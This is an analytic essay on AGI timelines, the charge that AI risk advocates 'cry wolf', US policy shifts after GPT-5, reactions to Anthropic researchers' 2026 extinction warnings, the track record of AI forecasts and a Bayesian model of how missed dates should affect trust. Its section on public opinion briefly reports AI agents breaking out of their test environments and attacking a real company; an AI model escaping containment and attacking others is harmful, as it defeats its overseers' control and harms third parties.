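OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people were disappointed. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, an issue of a weekly AI policy newsletter, attributes this partly to the name. OpenAI had taught people to expect a much bigger and far more capable model with each new number, but GPT-5 was a refinement. The launch also went badly because the software that chose which version of the model would answer was broken, usage limits were tight, and users disliked the new personality. Altman admitted that the company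 had "totally screwed up some things". *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Altman had been eager to suggest earlier in the year that AGI was close, but was now saying that the term was not useful.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, drew a much stronger conclusion, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had written "The Doomer narratives were wrong" in a long statement posted on 9 August.

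All the prominent dates for AGI were still in the future. Jack Clark said at the end of August that Anthropic's "powerful AI" could probably be built by the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027. AI 2027 had named 2027 as the most likely year, though most of its authors had later medians. Google DeepMind's researchers had called 2030 plausible. A disappointing model could justify lowering the chances of the earliest dates, but it couldn't prove any of them wrong. Krishnan's statement would be reasonable if "imminent" meant within a few months, but few of the people he was criticising had ever claimed AGI was that close.

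A modest drop in the odds would not have undone the case for preparing either. Someone who halved their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030 from 32% to 16% because of GPT-5 would still have been well above the 5% threshold in the earlier example. To rebut the case for preparing, Krishnan would have had to argue that the probability had fallen below the threshold, or that preparing cost more than its supporters thought.

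Sacks was mostly making a different claim, about the speed of "takeoff", another name for the intelligence explosion. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his argument. He said the "doomers" had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were becoming specialised. He thought this overtaking "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off".

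Takeoff speed and the date of AGI are separate questions. AGI could arrive in 2027 and improve slowly afterwards, or arrive in 2045 and become superintelligent within months. Close competition in August 2025 showed that no company had yet begun a runaway takeoff, but AI 2027 had not predicted one by then, since the fast part of its scenario begins in 2027. The competition did give Sacks some evidence against the idea that a single company would end up far ahead, because that outcome is less likely if several companies are still level when AI starts to do most AI research. But it was too early to tell how fast progress would be after that point.

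Sacks was also more careful than his best-known line suggests. He acknowledged that the models were improving strongly, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". He welcomed having five strong American companies and cheaper open models because they kept power from concentrating. But he also touched on timing when he called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself", a remark quoted in Lichtenberg (2025), *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*. A reader could easily conclude that he had refuted the early dates too.

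Several people replied that GPT-5 had not changed the trend. Transformer pointed to METR's measurements of time horizons, on which GPT-5 fell exactly where earlier progress would have put it. The AI safety researcher Rob Miles likewise thought the model was good but overhyped, and "not much of an update". A commenter on X who goes by Prinz argued that the verdict depended on which model OpenAI chose to call GPT-5. The company could have used the name four months earlier for o3, its reasoning model, or saved it for the unreleased model that had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI would have been just as capable, but Krishnan might have had no disappointment to cite.

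In the same issue, Transformer reported a weakness in the METR evidence. METR had just found that AI agents often wrote code that worked but needed repairs before anyone could use it, so scores on automated tests might overstate how useful the models were. This was a good reason to doubt that the trend led straight to AGI, but it applied to earlier models as well and was not evidence of a sudden slowdown.

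The replies also raised concerns about what officials would do next. Transformer warned that preparing for advanced AI would "seem less urgent" and that people like Sacks would have a false sense of security. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, an essay on LessWrong, compared the reaction to GPT-5 with the earlier reaction to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It argued that people had overreacted to R1 and that the same forces were now making them underrate OpenAI. It warned that Washington might conclude that progress towards AGI had stalled and make poor decisions.

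Even some sceptics thought AGI might be fairly close. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote in the New York Times that the chances of AGI by 2027 now seemed "remote". Asked on X about a range of 4 to 15 years, he said he might agree to 8 to 15, which would put AGI between about 2033 and 2040. An official who accepted Marcus's view would have had good reason to drop a plan that depended on AGI in 2027, but not to stop preparing for AGI.

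Krishnan objected again when Kokotajlo pushed his dates back. Vice President Vance had mentioned AI 2027 in public, so the scenario was known at the top of the administration. Marcus writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was angry because he felt misled. Marcus himself thought that "we have been building our world around a fantasy", although 2027 had not yet begun.

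### From dismissal to the September 2026 accord

The Trump administration had chosen light regulation well before GPT-5. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three days later he signed another order that effectively ended the testing requirements. Krishnan's and Sacks's statements in August therefore can't explain the policy, though they gave the administration another argument for keeping it. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was still warning in January 2026 that pessimism could cost America the AI race.

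Policy began to change in 2026 because one model, Anthropic's Mythos, was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the government considered it a national security risk. Platformer reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand early access from roughly 50 companies to 120. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers and the government at once. They could act on these concerns without deciding when AGI would arrive.

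In June 2026 Anthropic halted access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Euronews (2026) reported that the European Commission treated this as further evidence that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. A year earlier, von der Leyen had used a forecast to show how quickly AI could upset Europe's plans. This time the Commission could point to a service that European users had already lost, which is harder to dismiss as marketing than a forecast is.

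On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Thirteen months after its advisers dismissed the "doomers", the administration was asking for some of the precautions that people worried about AI risk had long wanted.

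The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November in *What's In A Name?*. An executive order signed on the same day as the accord told federal agencies to do the same, without changing the legal definition. The accord's name therefore doesn't mean that the White House had come to accept early dates for superintelligence, and a forecaster who had predicted superintelligence by 2027 could not count the name as a success.

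Sacks remained opposed to stricter rules. In November 2026 Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and let the government block dangerous training. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. That objection does not depend on how soon AGI arrives.

It is hard to say whether the dismissals of August 2025 delayed any of this. Transformer's fear that officials would feel less urgency was reasonable, but these officials had already opposed safety requirements, and they changed course within about a year. A missed date, or one that people wrongly thought had been missed, may influence undecided officials more.

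### Why officials drop the condition

Officials have to set a sum of money for each programme in a budget, and legislators have to vote for or against a bill. Neither can easily act on a spread of probabilities. Under the cost-loss rule this needn't lead to bad decisions, but it makes decisions harder to defend in public. If a minister says there is a one-in-ten chance of AGI by 2030, people will reply that it probably won't happen. It is easier to say that the government expects AGI by then, even though that claim will be harder to defend later.

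A year is also useful in a speech. Von der Leyen needed only two sentences to tell an audience of budget specialists how fast expectations about AI had changed. But a short claim with a date is just as easy to dismiss. Krishnan could answer "AGI is imminent" by pointing to a disappointing product. That reply would not have worked against "a 10% chance of AGI by 2030 is enough to justify safety testing", because one product launch is weak evidence about the probability and no evidence about the cost of the tests.

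Opponents of near dates also differ in their politics. The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen saw the dates as advertising by AI companies, and according to Combs, groups like the ICCL have accused technology executives of using fear to draw governments into an AI race. Sacks wanted America to win that race and saw the predictions as scare stories that could hinder it. Someone who cites an early date to argue for safety measures can therefore lose the trust of both people who want the industry regulated and people who don't.

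## The charge that AI risk advocates cry wolf, and the record so far

Some people in the field expected this loss of trust. In June 2023 a researcher who shared the concern about AI told colleagues on an online forum that their campaign to warn the public might have succeeded too early. Many of the best-known AI scientists and company heads had just endorsed warnings about extinction, and governments had promised to look into the danger. The researcher thought that AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps twenty or thirty, but colleagues outside the field were getting the impression from the news that it was close.

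The researcher imagined 2028 in a world where the longer timelines were right. AI would have brought benefits and some real harms, but nothing near a catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 would look silly, as *The Limits to Growth* does to many people now. Yet the most dangerous period might be just starting, and politicians who had embarrassed themselves by heeding the first alarm would be harder to persuade again.

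The researcher therefore advised colleagues to say plainly that nobody knew when such AI would arrive and that it could well take more than a decade, but that the work still had to start early. The researcher also advised them not to gloat about winning the public debate, since they might lose it again within five years, and to stay on good terms with researchers who study AI's present harms, because those researchers would probably look right in 2028.

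Several commenters thought the worry was overdone. They argued that even if the most powerful AI was decades away, AI would keep doing new and impressive things, so nobody in 2033 would think the warnings of 2023 had been about nothing. The researcher accepted this as a strong counter-argument. But another commenter expected that people who saw mostly benefits would conclude that AI was harmless and accuse the "doomers" of having slowed down something wonderful.

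AI has since advanced much faster than the researcher expected, so nobody yet knows how the public would react to a long, uneventful wait.

### The sceptics' case

In late 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, told a panel at the newspaper's DealBook Summit that there was "a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

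Sceptics can point to a long record of AI forecasts that missed their dates. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a public website, lists examples going back to 1958. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. The archive also includes people who shaped the debate about AI risk, such as Yudkowsky, who guessed in 2001 that an AI would begin its final, runaway stage of self-improvement between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

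In early 2026, Marcus made the charge against more recent forecasts in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He quoted the writer Casey Mock, who called the predictions of the "doomer community" wrong "nearly without exception". Marcus thought talk of imminent AGI had given AI companies free publicity and convinced the American government that it had to have their products. He also feared "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". The false alarms bother him because he wants much more work on AI safety and thinks that even ten or twenty years would not be long to prepare.

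Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, places the fear of AI in a long tradition of alarmism. After the First World War, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller thinks Morgenthau lost credibility because he was so certain and the years passed without such a war. He thinks today's alarmists have been more "cagey", since those who give AI a 10% chance of ending humanity within a decade can say they were "90 percent right" if humanity survives.

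There can be no list of extinction warnings that came true, because no one would survive to compile it. A fair list is possible for smaller disasters, but it depends heavily on what the compiler counts as a failure. The list in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an article from the American think tank CSIS, includes a pundit's 2019 warning of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions of people. Covid-19 followed within a year and, by the article's figure, killed 7 million. The pundit overestimated the death toll, but a health minister who had acted on the warning would have had no reason to regret it.

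Other critics focus less on the record than on who benefits from the warnings. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises how powerful a product is. In PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport called the same behaviour "doom trolling". Jones argues that people who keep hearing round numbers no longer know what to believe, and so may dismiss real dangers, such as rogue AI building biological weapons.

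Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that predictions of technological doom in the late 1990s helped distract the United States from the growing threat of Islamist terrorism. Chorev and Predd had used the September 11 attacks to argue that officials should plan for the worst. The two readings are compatible, since a government that plans for the worst can still plan for the wrong threat.

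The sceptics' complaints are in some tension. Mock says that the predictions have been wrong, while the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, in *Fear Is Not an Argument* (2026), called the claim that AI might soon kill everyone "vague and unfalsifiable". No single prediction can have both faults, but a movement can if some of its members give dates that prove wrong and others give no dates.

### The search for a false alarm

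In early 2025 a supporter of AI safety work searched for specific forecasts of AI catastrophe that had since proved false. None of the prominent accusations of crying wolf that the supporter examined cited one, and a request for examples on Twitter produced none that qualified. The supporter admitted that this was weak evidence, because fewer than 10,000 people had seen the request, many of them already sympathetic, and nobody can read everything a movement has said.

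Critics mostly cited calls for precaution. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In May 2023, scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Neither document predicted a catastrophe or gave a date for one. Critics nevertheless treated the request for a pause as a prediction that disaster would follow without one, and took the lack of disaster as proof that the prediction was wrong.

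This is the same mistake people make about planning dates, applied to policy. Under the cost-loss rule, someone may want a precaution against a harm that has only a 5% chance of happening, while expecting that it probably won't happen. The mistake was still common in 2026. Jones writes that, according to the industry, "Unimaginable risks were imminent", and links those words to a news report about the May 2023 statement, but the statement didn't mention timing.

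Other familiar examples also turned out to be weak. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it worried about misinformation and other misuse, and did not say that the model might end the world. Critics accused Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, of crying wolf, but in 2023 he predicted AI smarter than people within five to twenty years, a period that doesn't end until 2043.

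The supporter conceded that some groups had proposed strict rules at thresholds that now look far too low. The Future Society, a non-profit, had suggested that models trained with as few as 10²³ arithmetic operations could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. By Epoch AI's estimate, Meta had already released a model above that threshold without incident. A Twitter user also said that the protest group StopAI had once called for the deletion of every such model. The supporter could not confirm this but regarded it as the most straightforward case of crying wolf. The supporter also accepted that critics had reason to be suspicious of Yudkowsky's refusal to give dates, because a predicted disaster without a date can be put off forever.

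Most importantly, the supporter conceded that if AI capable of overpowering humanity did not appear within ten years at most, it would be fair to say that the AI safety community had cried wolf. The supporter thought superintelligence more likely than not to arrive in that time. Few of the movement's defenders have offered a forecast with a deadline like this.

The search is a good answer to people who say that AI was supposed to have killed everyone by now, but a poor one to Lemire, because advocates have rarely put a date on the catastrophe itself and so there were few dates that could fail. The closest entry in the archive is from 1993, when the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end "shortly after". Yudkowsky's guess of 2001 also failed, but it was about when AI would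 take off and included no prediction that disaster would follow.

### What the Anthropic researchers said in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. Two days later Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the main post had more than 150 million views. Two of Coxon's former colleagues supported him publicly the same night. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced what all three had written.

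| Speaker | Claim | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, former Anthropic researcher | People building AI believe that it could kill everyone | By the end of the decade | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | AI could kill all humans | Within the next decade, so by September 2036 | More than 10% |
| Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced AI at Anthropic | AI could cause human extinction or something similarly bad | In the next few years | None given |

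None of them said that everyone would die by 2030 or any other date. Coxon's best-known sentence was partly a report of what other people believed. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", which would be true if they believed it, even if they were mistaken. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that they believed it. Coxon also said that senior people expressed more fear in private than in public, but outsiders can't verify this, as Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* noted.

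Journalists quickly mixed up the two periods. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) attributed Hubinger's ten years to Coxon, who had spoken of the end of the decade. Axios made the opposite mistake, reporting that all three had warned of destruction "this decade".

Most of the coverage kept the word "could", but Jones wrote that Coxon had quit over fears that AI "will wipe out humanity". Marcus (2026) addressed his reply, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, to the CNN presenter who had interviewed Coxon. The full headline ends with "by 2030", and someone who gave extinction by that date a 5% chance could agree with it. The article was fairer than its headline. Marcus wrote that Coxon had said humanity "might" not be here in five years, quoted Hubinger's estimate in full, and defended Coxon against false stories about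 his career. He then argued against the possibility itself, saying that nobody had convincingly explained how a superintelligent machine would kill everyone.

Coxon's interviews gave people some reason to think he was claiming more than he had in writing. i24NEWS reported that he told CNN the risk from current models was low, and that his main concern was an intelligence explosion, which could begin as early as the following year. But its headline described him as warning that the scenario in which everyone dies was "coming soon". In *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, the transcript service Grabien also put the words "That is coming soon" under a headline about the chance that everyone could die. A viewer who remembered only those words would think Coxon had made an unqualified prediction.

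Most of the serious criticism was about evidence. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but thought Hubinger's figure was "plucked out of thin air" and complained that no one had asked how Hubinger arrived at it. A month later, Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* described Hinton telling the BBC's Newsnight that an estimate above 10% was "not unreasonable". The presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." Axios conceded that readers could not assess such warnings, but said it would be reckless to ignore them when they came from people who had seen unreleased models.

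Coxon answered the charge of hype by telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer gained if the company's value rose. That is good evidence that he was sincere, but it has no bearing on whether he was right.

Hubinger's estimate is a forecast, but it is hard to test. "More than 10%" covers anything from 11% to near certainty, so he may well have thought humanity more likely than not to be alive in September 2036. If it isn't, no one will be left to check. He also tied the danger to the lack of a plan for making superintelligence safe, so he could reasonably say in 2036 that someone had found one in time. Mueller is right that a forecaster in this position can hardly be proved wrong, but the same is true of any honest estimate of a small chance of disaster, including the ones that engineers make for dams. Engineers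 can at least point to the failure rates of other dams, and Ball found that kind of evidence missing for AI.

### How the forecasts have scored

Nobody can yet score the forecasts of extinction, but many forecasts of AI progress can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed the previous eighteen months. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic.

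| What was forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
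| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | Apparently September 2026 |

The last row is the most striking. The researchers answered in December 2024. Less than two years later, Todd writes, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from a mathematics institute, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

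Todd is not neutral. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and a finding that progress beat expectations supports that argument. But he lists his own errors, and his two clear misses were both underestimates. He blames them partly on hedging between the old rate of progress and the faster one that began in 2024. He also reports that most forecasters, including him, rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

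"Almost everyone" is too strong, however, because accuracy depended a lot on who was asked and when. Epoch AI scored an earlier set of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median was nearly exact on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%), 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and fairly close elsewhere.

AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, gives the optimists a much worse record than Todd does. By August 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed. Three of the misses came from company heads: Amodei on AI writing code, Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only correct forecast was of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

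The two verdicts differ mainly because the ledger's editors ask whether something happened by the stated date, while Todd asks how late it was. He suggests that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. The editors count a year's delay as a miss. Todd's rule leaves open how to adjust longer forecasts. AGI "in two years" would mean three years if leaders are always about a year late, but could mean six if things take up to three times as long as they say. Only the short forecasts have come due, so it isn't yet clear from the record which reading is right.

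A forecaster can also have an excellent record without being able to foresee disasters, because someone who predicts every year that none will strike is right until one does. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a large tournament about threats to human survival. Individual forecasters beat the public but not two simple algorithms, one of which assumed that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen.

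The sceptics' own predictions have had less scrutiny. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* grades the writer Luu had seen cited most often as an authority against AI. Luu discloses that he owns index funds, has no job in the industry, and once failed an interview at an AI laboratory. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* sums up his results as "one wrong prediction after another". For example, in November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026, and Google and Microsoft each grew by more than 14% in 2025.

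Luu thought the reasoning mattered more than the count. Zitron had used an outside firm's estimate of Facebook's traffic to argue that Meta was in decline, but Meta's own figures showed no decline. Zitron's claims were mostly about business, though, and a sceptic who is wrong about Meta's revenue could still be right to doubt that AGI is close.

These scores don't measure whether AI will be dangerous, but people who expected rapid progress have recently scored better than people who expected little. That makes the long list of failed dates that sceptics cite less useful as a guide to the next few years. Marcus wrote in 2025 that the risk from AGI only became relevant if machines could outcompete human scientists, and that he saw no evidence of this outside "menial work". By that test, AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are a reason to take the risk more seriously.

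### Forecasts that both sides can claim

In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He was speaking about software in general. When the six months were up, he told Marc Benioff, the Salesforce chief executive, who was interviewing him, that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Asked to be more exact, he said it held "on many teams, not uniformly, everywhere".

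*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded that Amodei's prediction was probably false in any straightforward sense. The author blamed Amodei rather than the press, and noted that he had an incentive to make progress look fast. A year after the remark, John Gruber reached a milder verdict in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026). He had marked the date in his calendar, expecting to laugh, but found that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" and that AI might well be producing 90% of all lines of code.

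The disagreement arises because the number counts lines of code. AI can write 90% of them while people still decide what to build, check the result and do most of the difficult work. The claim could therefore come true with most programmers still employed, even though a headline about it suggests that they are nearly redundant. By January 2026 Amodei had moved on to a harder milestone. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* quotes him saying that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most, or maybe all, of a software engineer's work from start to finish. That period ends in January 2027.

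*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a sceptical essay from late 2025, describes two ways to avoid admitting a missed date. One is to reinterpret the prediction until it comes true, as the essay accuses Amodei of doing. The other is to postpone the date a year at a time, as Musk has done with self-driving cars. The essay counts AI 2027 as a milder case of the second, though it accepts that there is nothing wrong with a reasonable adjustment. The AI Futures group later brought its dates closer again, which it would have had no reason to do if it were only making excuses. The essay's own main prediction, that an AI bubble would burst, had no date. One commenter agreed that the movement would lose some credibility if it predicted AGI too early, but replied that a 10% chance was more than enough to justify its work.

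OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and announced that month in *Research acceleration* that it had done so. The company both chose the term and judged whether its agents met it. In November it reported, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that the agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the March figure. A supporter can argue that this justifies the term "intern", while a sceptic can answer that a human intern who failed about half of such short tasks would not be good enough.

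People who compile lists of failed predictions also have some discretion over what counts as a failure. In 2016 Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training them. The archive marks this as false because there are now more radiologists than before. That is a fair objection to his advice about training, but it doesn't settle whether AI reads scans better than people do. The archive also records as a failed prediction Mark Zuckerberg's statement, from the same year, that "one of our goals" for the next five to ten years was to exceed human abilities in vision, hearing, language and general cognition, although he was announcing an aim. The archive's only labels are "falsified" and "open", so it has no place for a forecast that came true.

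Generous graders can inflate a record just as easily. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil often say that 86% of his predictions were right. In an earlier review of futurists, Luu traced the figure to a count of 147 predictions. Of these, 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Without those 12, the score is 78%.

AGI is the vaguest milestone. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) mentions that Nvidia's head, Huang, greeted OpenAI's new Astra model with the words "AGI has arrived". The archive's entry on Minsky says that the problem of general intelligence "is not solved today". Someone who had predicted AGI by 2026 could therefore cite Huang to claim success, and a critic could cite the archive to call the prediction a false alarm. Forecasts of a score on a particular test avoid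 this problem, but hardly anyone outside the field would remember them.

### Whether the public has stopped listening

Coxon's posts drew attention even though they contained nothing new, which suggests that years of warnings had not worn out the audience. Gizmodo's writers were "gobsmacked" by the reaction to what they called "not-at-all breaking news", and Coxon said he was revealing no secrets.

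Polls from the same period show widespread concern in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, from Our World in Data, reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Jones says that people are becoming "increasingly suspicious" of the industry's claims but cites no survey of trust.

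The polls measure concern about AI, not trust in the people who warn about it. The Inquirer attributes part of the American backlash to electricity bills, jobs and the local effects of data centres. AI agents had also broken out of their test environments that summer and attacked a real company, so people had reasons to worry that didn't depend on anyone's forecast. A voter could be afraid of AI and still think Hubinger had made up his number. To detect a crying-wolf effect, pollsters would have to ask the same people about the same speakers before and after a well-known date passed.

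The politicians the researcher worried about in 2023 are still staking their reputations on the warnings. Ball reports that the American senator Bernie Sanders told Newsnight you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves say such things.

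## How much credibility a missed date should cost

A forecaster who turns out to be wrong should lose some trust, so a poll that measured the loss after a missed date couldn't show whether it was fair. The fair amount depends on how confident the forecaster was and on what others were forecasting at the time. Probability theory offers a way to calculate it.

### One date and two forecasters

Suppose a listener is choosing between two people who disagree about AGI, a source who thinks it is near and a rival who doubts it. The listener should move towards whichever of them gave the higher probability to what actually happened. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, says how far:

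new odds that the source is right = old odds × (probability the source gave to what happened ÷ probability the rival gave to it)

"Trust" here means only the listener's probability that the source's forecast is the right one. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) note in *Formal models of source reliability* that researchers who build such models often use the word in a similarly narrow sense, for a listener's estimate of a source's reliability.

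In this hypothetical example, the source gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of a certain year, and the rival gives it 10%. The listener has no reason to prefer either, so the odds start at 1 to 1 and trust in the source is 50%. The source's forecast implies a 60% chance that the year ends without AGI, and the rival's implies 90%. If that happens, the odds become 60 to 90, or 2 to 3, and trust in the source falls to 40%. If AGI arrives, the odds become 40 to 10, or 4 to 1, and trust rises to 80%.

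Now suppose the listener heard "95%", perhaps because a headline had turned "could" into "will". When the year ends without AGI, the listener believes the source gave this outcome only a 5% chance. The odds become 5 to 90, and trust falls to about 5%. The listener has calculated correctly, and a source who really had said 95% would deserve that loss of trust.

| What the listener heard | Trust if the year passes without AGI | Trust if AGI arrives |
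|---|---|---|
| A pure planning assumption | 50% | 50% |
| "20%" | 47% | 67% |
| "40%" | 40% | 80% |
| "70%" | 25% | 88% |
| "95%" | 5% | 90% |
| "100%" | 0% | 91% |

Trust that has fallen to zero can never recover under this rule, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Few people are that unforgiving, and most speakers who say that AGI "will" arrive don't mean that they are 100% certain.

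If AGI does arrive, a listener who heard "95%" gives the source some extra trust, but too little to make up for the trust lost if it doesn't. Suppose the true chance was 40%. If the listener heard that number correctly, trust ends at 80% four times in ten and at 40% six times in ten, which averages 56%. If the listener heard "95%", the average is about 39%. So in this example an accurate forecaster can expect to gain trust with a listener who hears the number correctly and to lose it with one who doesn't. Even with the first listener, trust is more likely to fall than rise, because six times in ten the year passes without AGI.

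These averages include the cases in which AGI arrives, but people who check forecasts only at certain times will leave some cases out. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes people who evaluate forecasts only after a catastrophe, which rewards forecasters for always predicting one. People who check AI forecasts only after a named year has passed uneventfully create the opposite incentive, because a forecaster who always predicts that nothing will happen looks right every time.

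Missing a date that was purely a planning assumption should not change how much people trust whoever gave it. In the earlier cost-loss example, preparing was worthwhile whenever the chance of AGI was above 5%, so the rival, who put it at 10%, would also have told people to assume AGI by that year. Since both would have given the same advice, the passing of the year can't show which of them was right.

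Real listeners may not be sure that a planning statement implies no forecast. Someone who hears only "assume AGI by 2030" may reasonably suspect that people who talk like this tend to expect AGI early, and may guess that the speaker's probability is about 25%. On that guess, if 2030 passes without AGI, the listener's trust falls from 50% to 45%. Speakers can avoid even this small loss by stating their own probability.

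### Doubts that begin before the date

The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen objected before the end of 2026, and a listener can have good reason to lose trust in a speaker as soon as they hear a claim. Merdes and colleagues give the example of Anna, who sees an acquaintance claim on social media that vaccination causes autism. Anna believes that it doesn't, so she should think the acquaintance less reliable. But if she had thought the acquaintance very reliable, she should also become a little less sure that vaccination doesn't cause autism.

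In a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, one of those that Merdes and colleagues compare, a source is either perfectly reliable or no better than a coin toss. Suppose a listener gives AGI by a certain date a 10% chance and thinks a speaker is equally likely to be either kind of source. The speaker then says flatly that AGI will arrive by that date. By the listener's estimate, a reliable speaker would have a 10% chance of saying so, and a coin-tosser would have a 50% chance. The odds that the speaker is reliable therefore fall to 1 to 5, and the listener's trust drops from 50% to 17% on the day of the announcement.

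Meanwhile, the listener's estimate of the probability that AGI will arrive by the date rises from 10% to 25%. A startling claim can therefore persuade people while making them trust the speaker less. No real source is perfectly reliable or completely random, but Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for this model when they tested how people revise their trust in sources.

### Repeated claims and many voices

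Advocates often repeat their warnings, so small losses of credibility add up. Suppose the source says every January that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving that year, while the rival says 2%. After one year without AGI, a listener's trust in the source falls from 50% to 45%. After five, it is down to 27%. The listener should have serious doubts by then but shouldn't dismiss the source, because even if 20% was right every time, there was about a one-in-three chance of five misses in a row.

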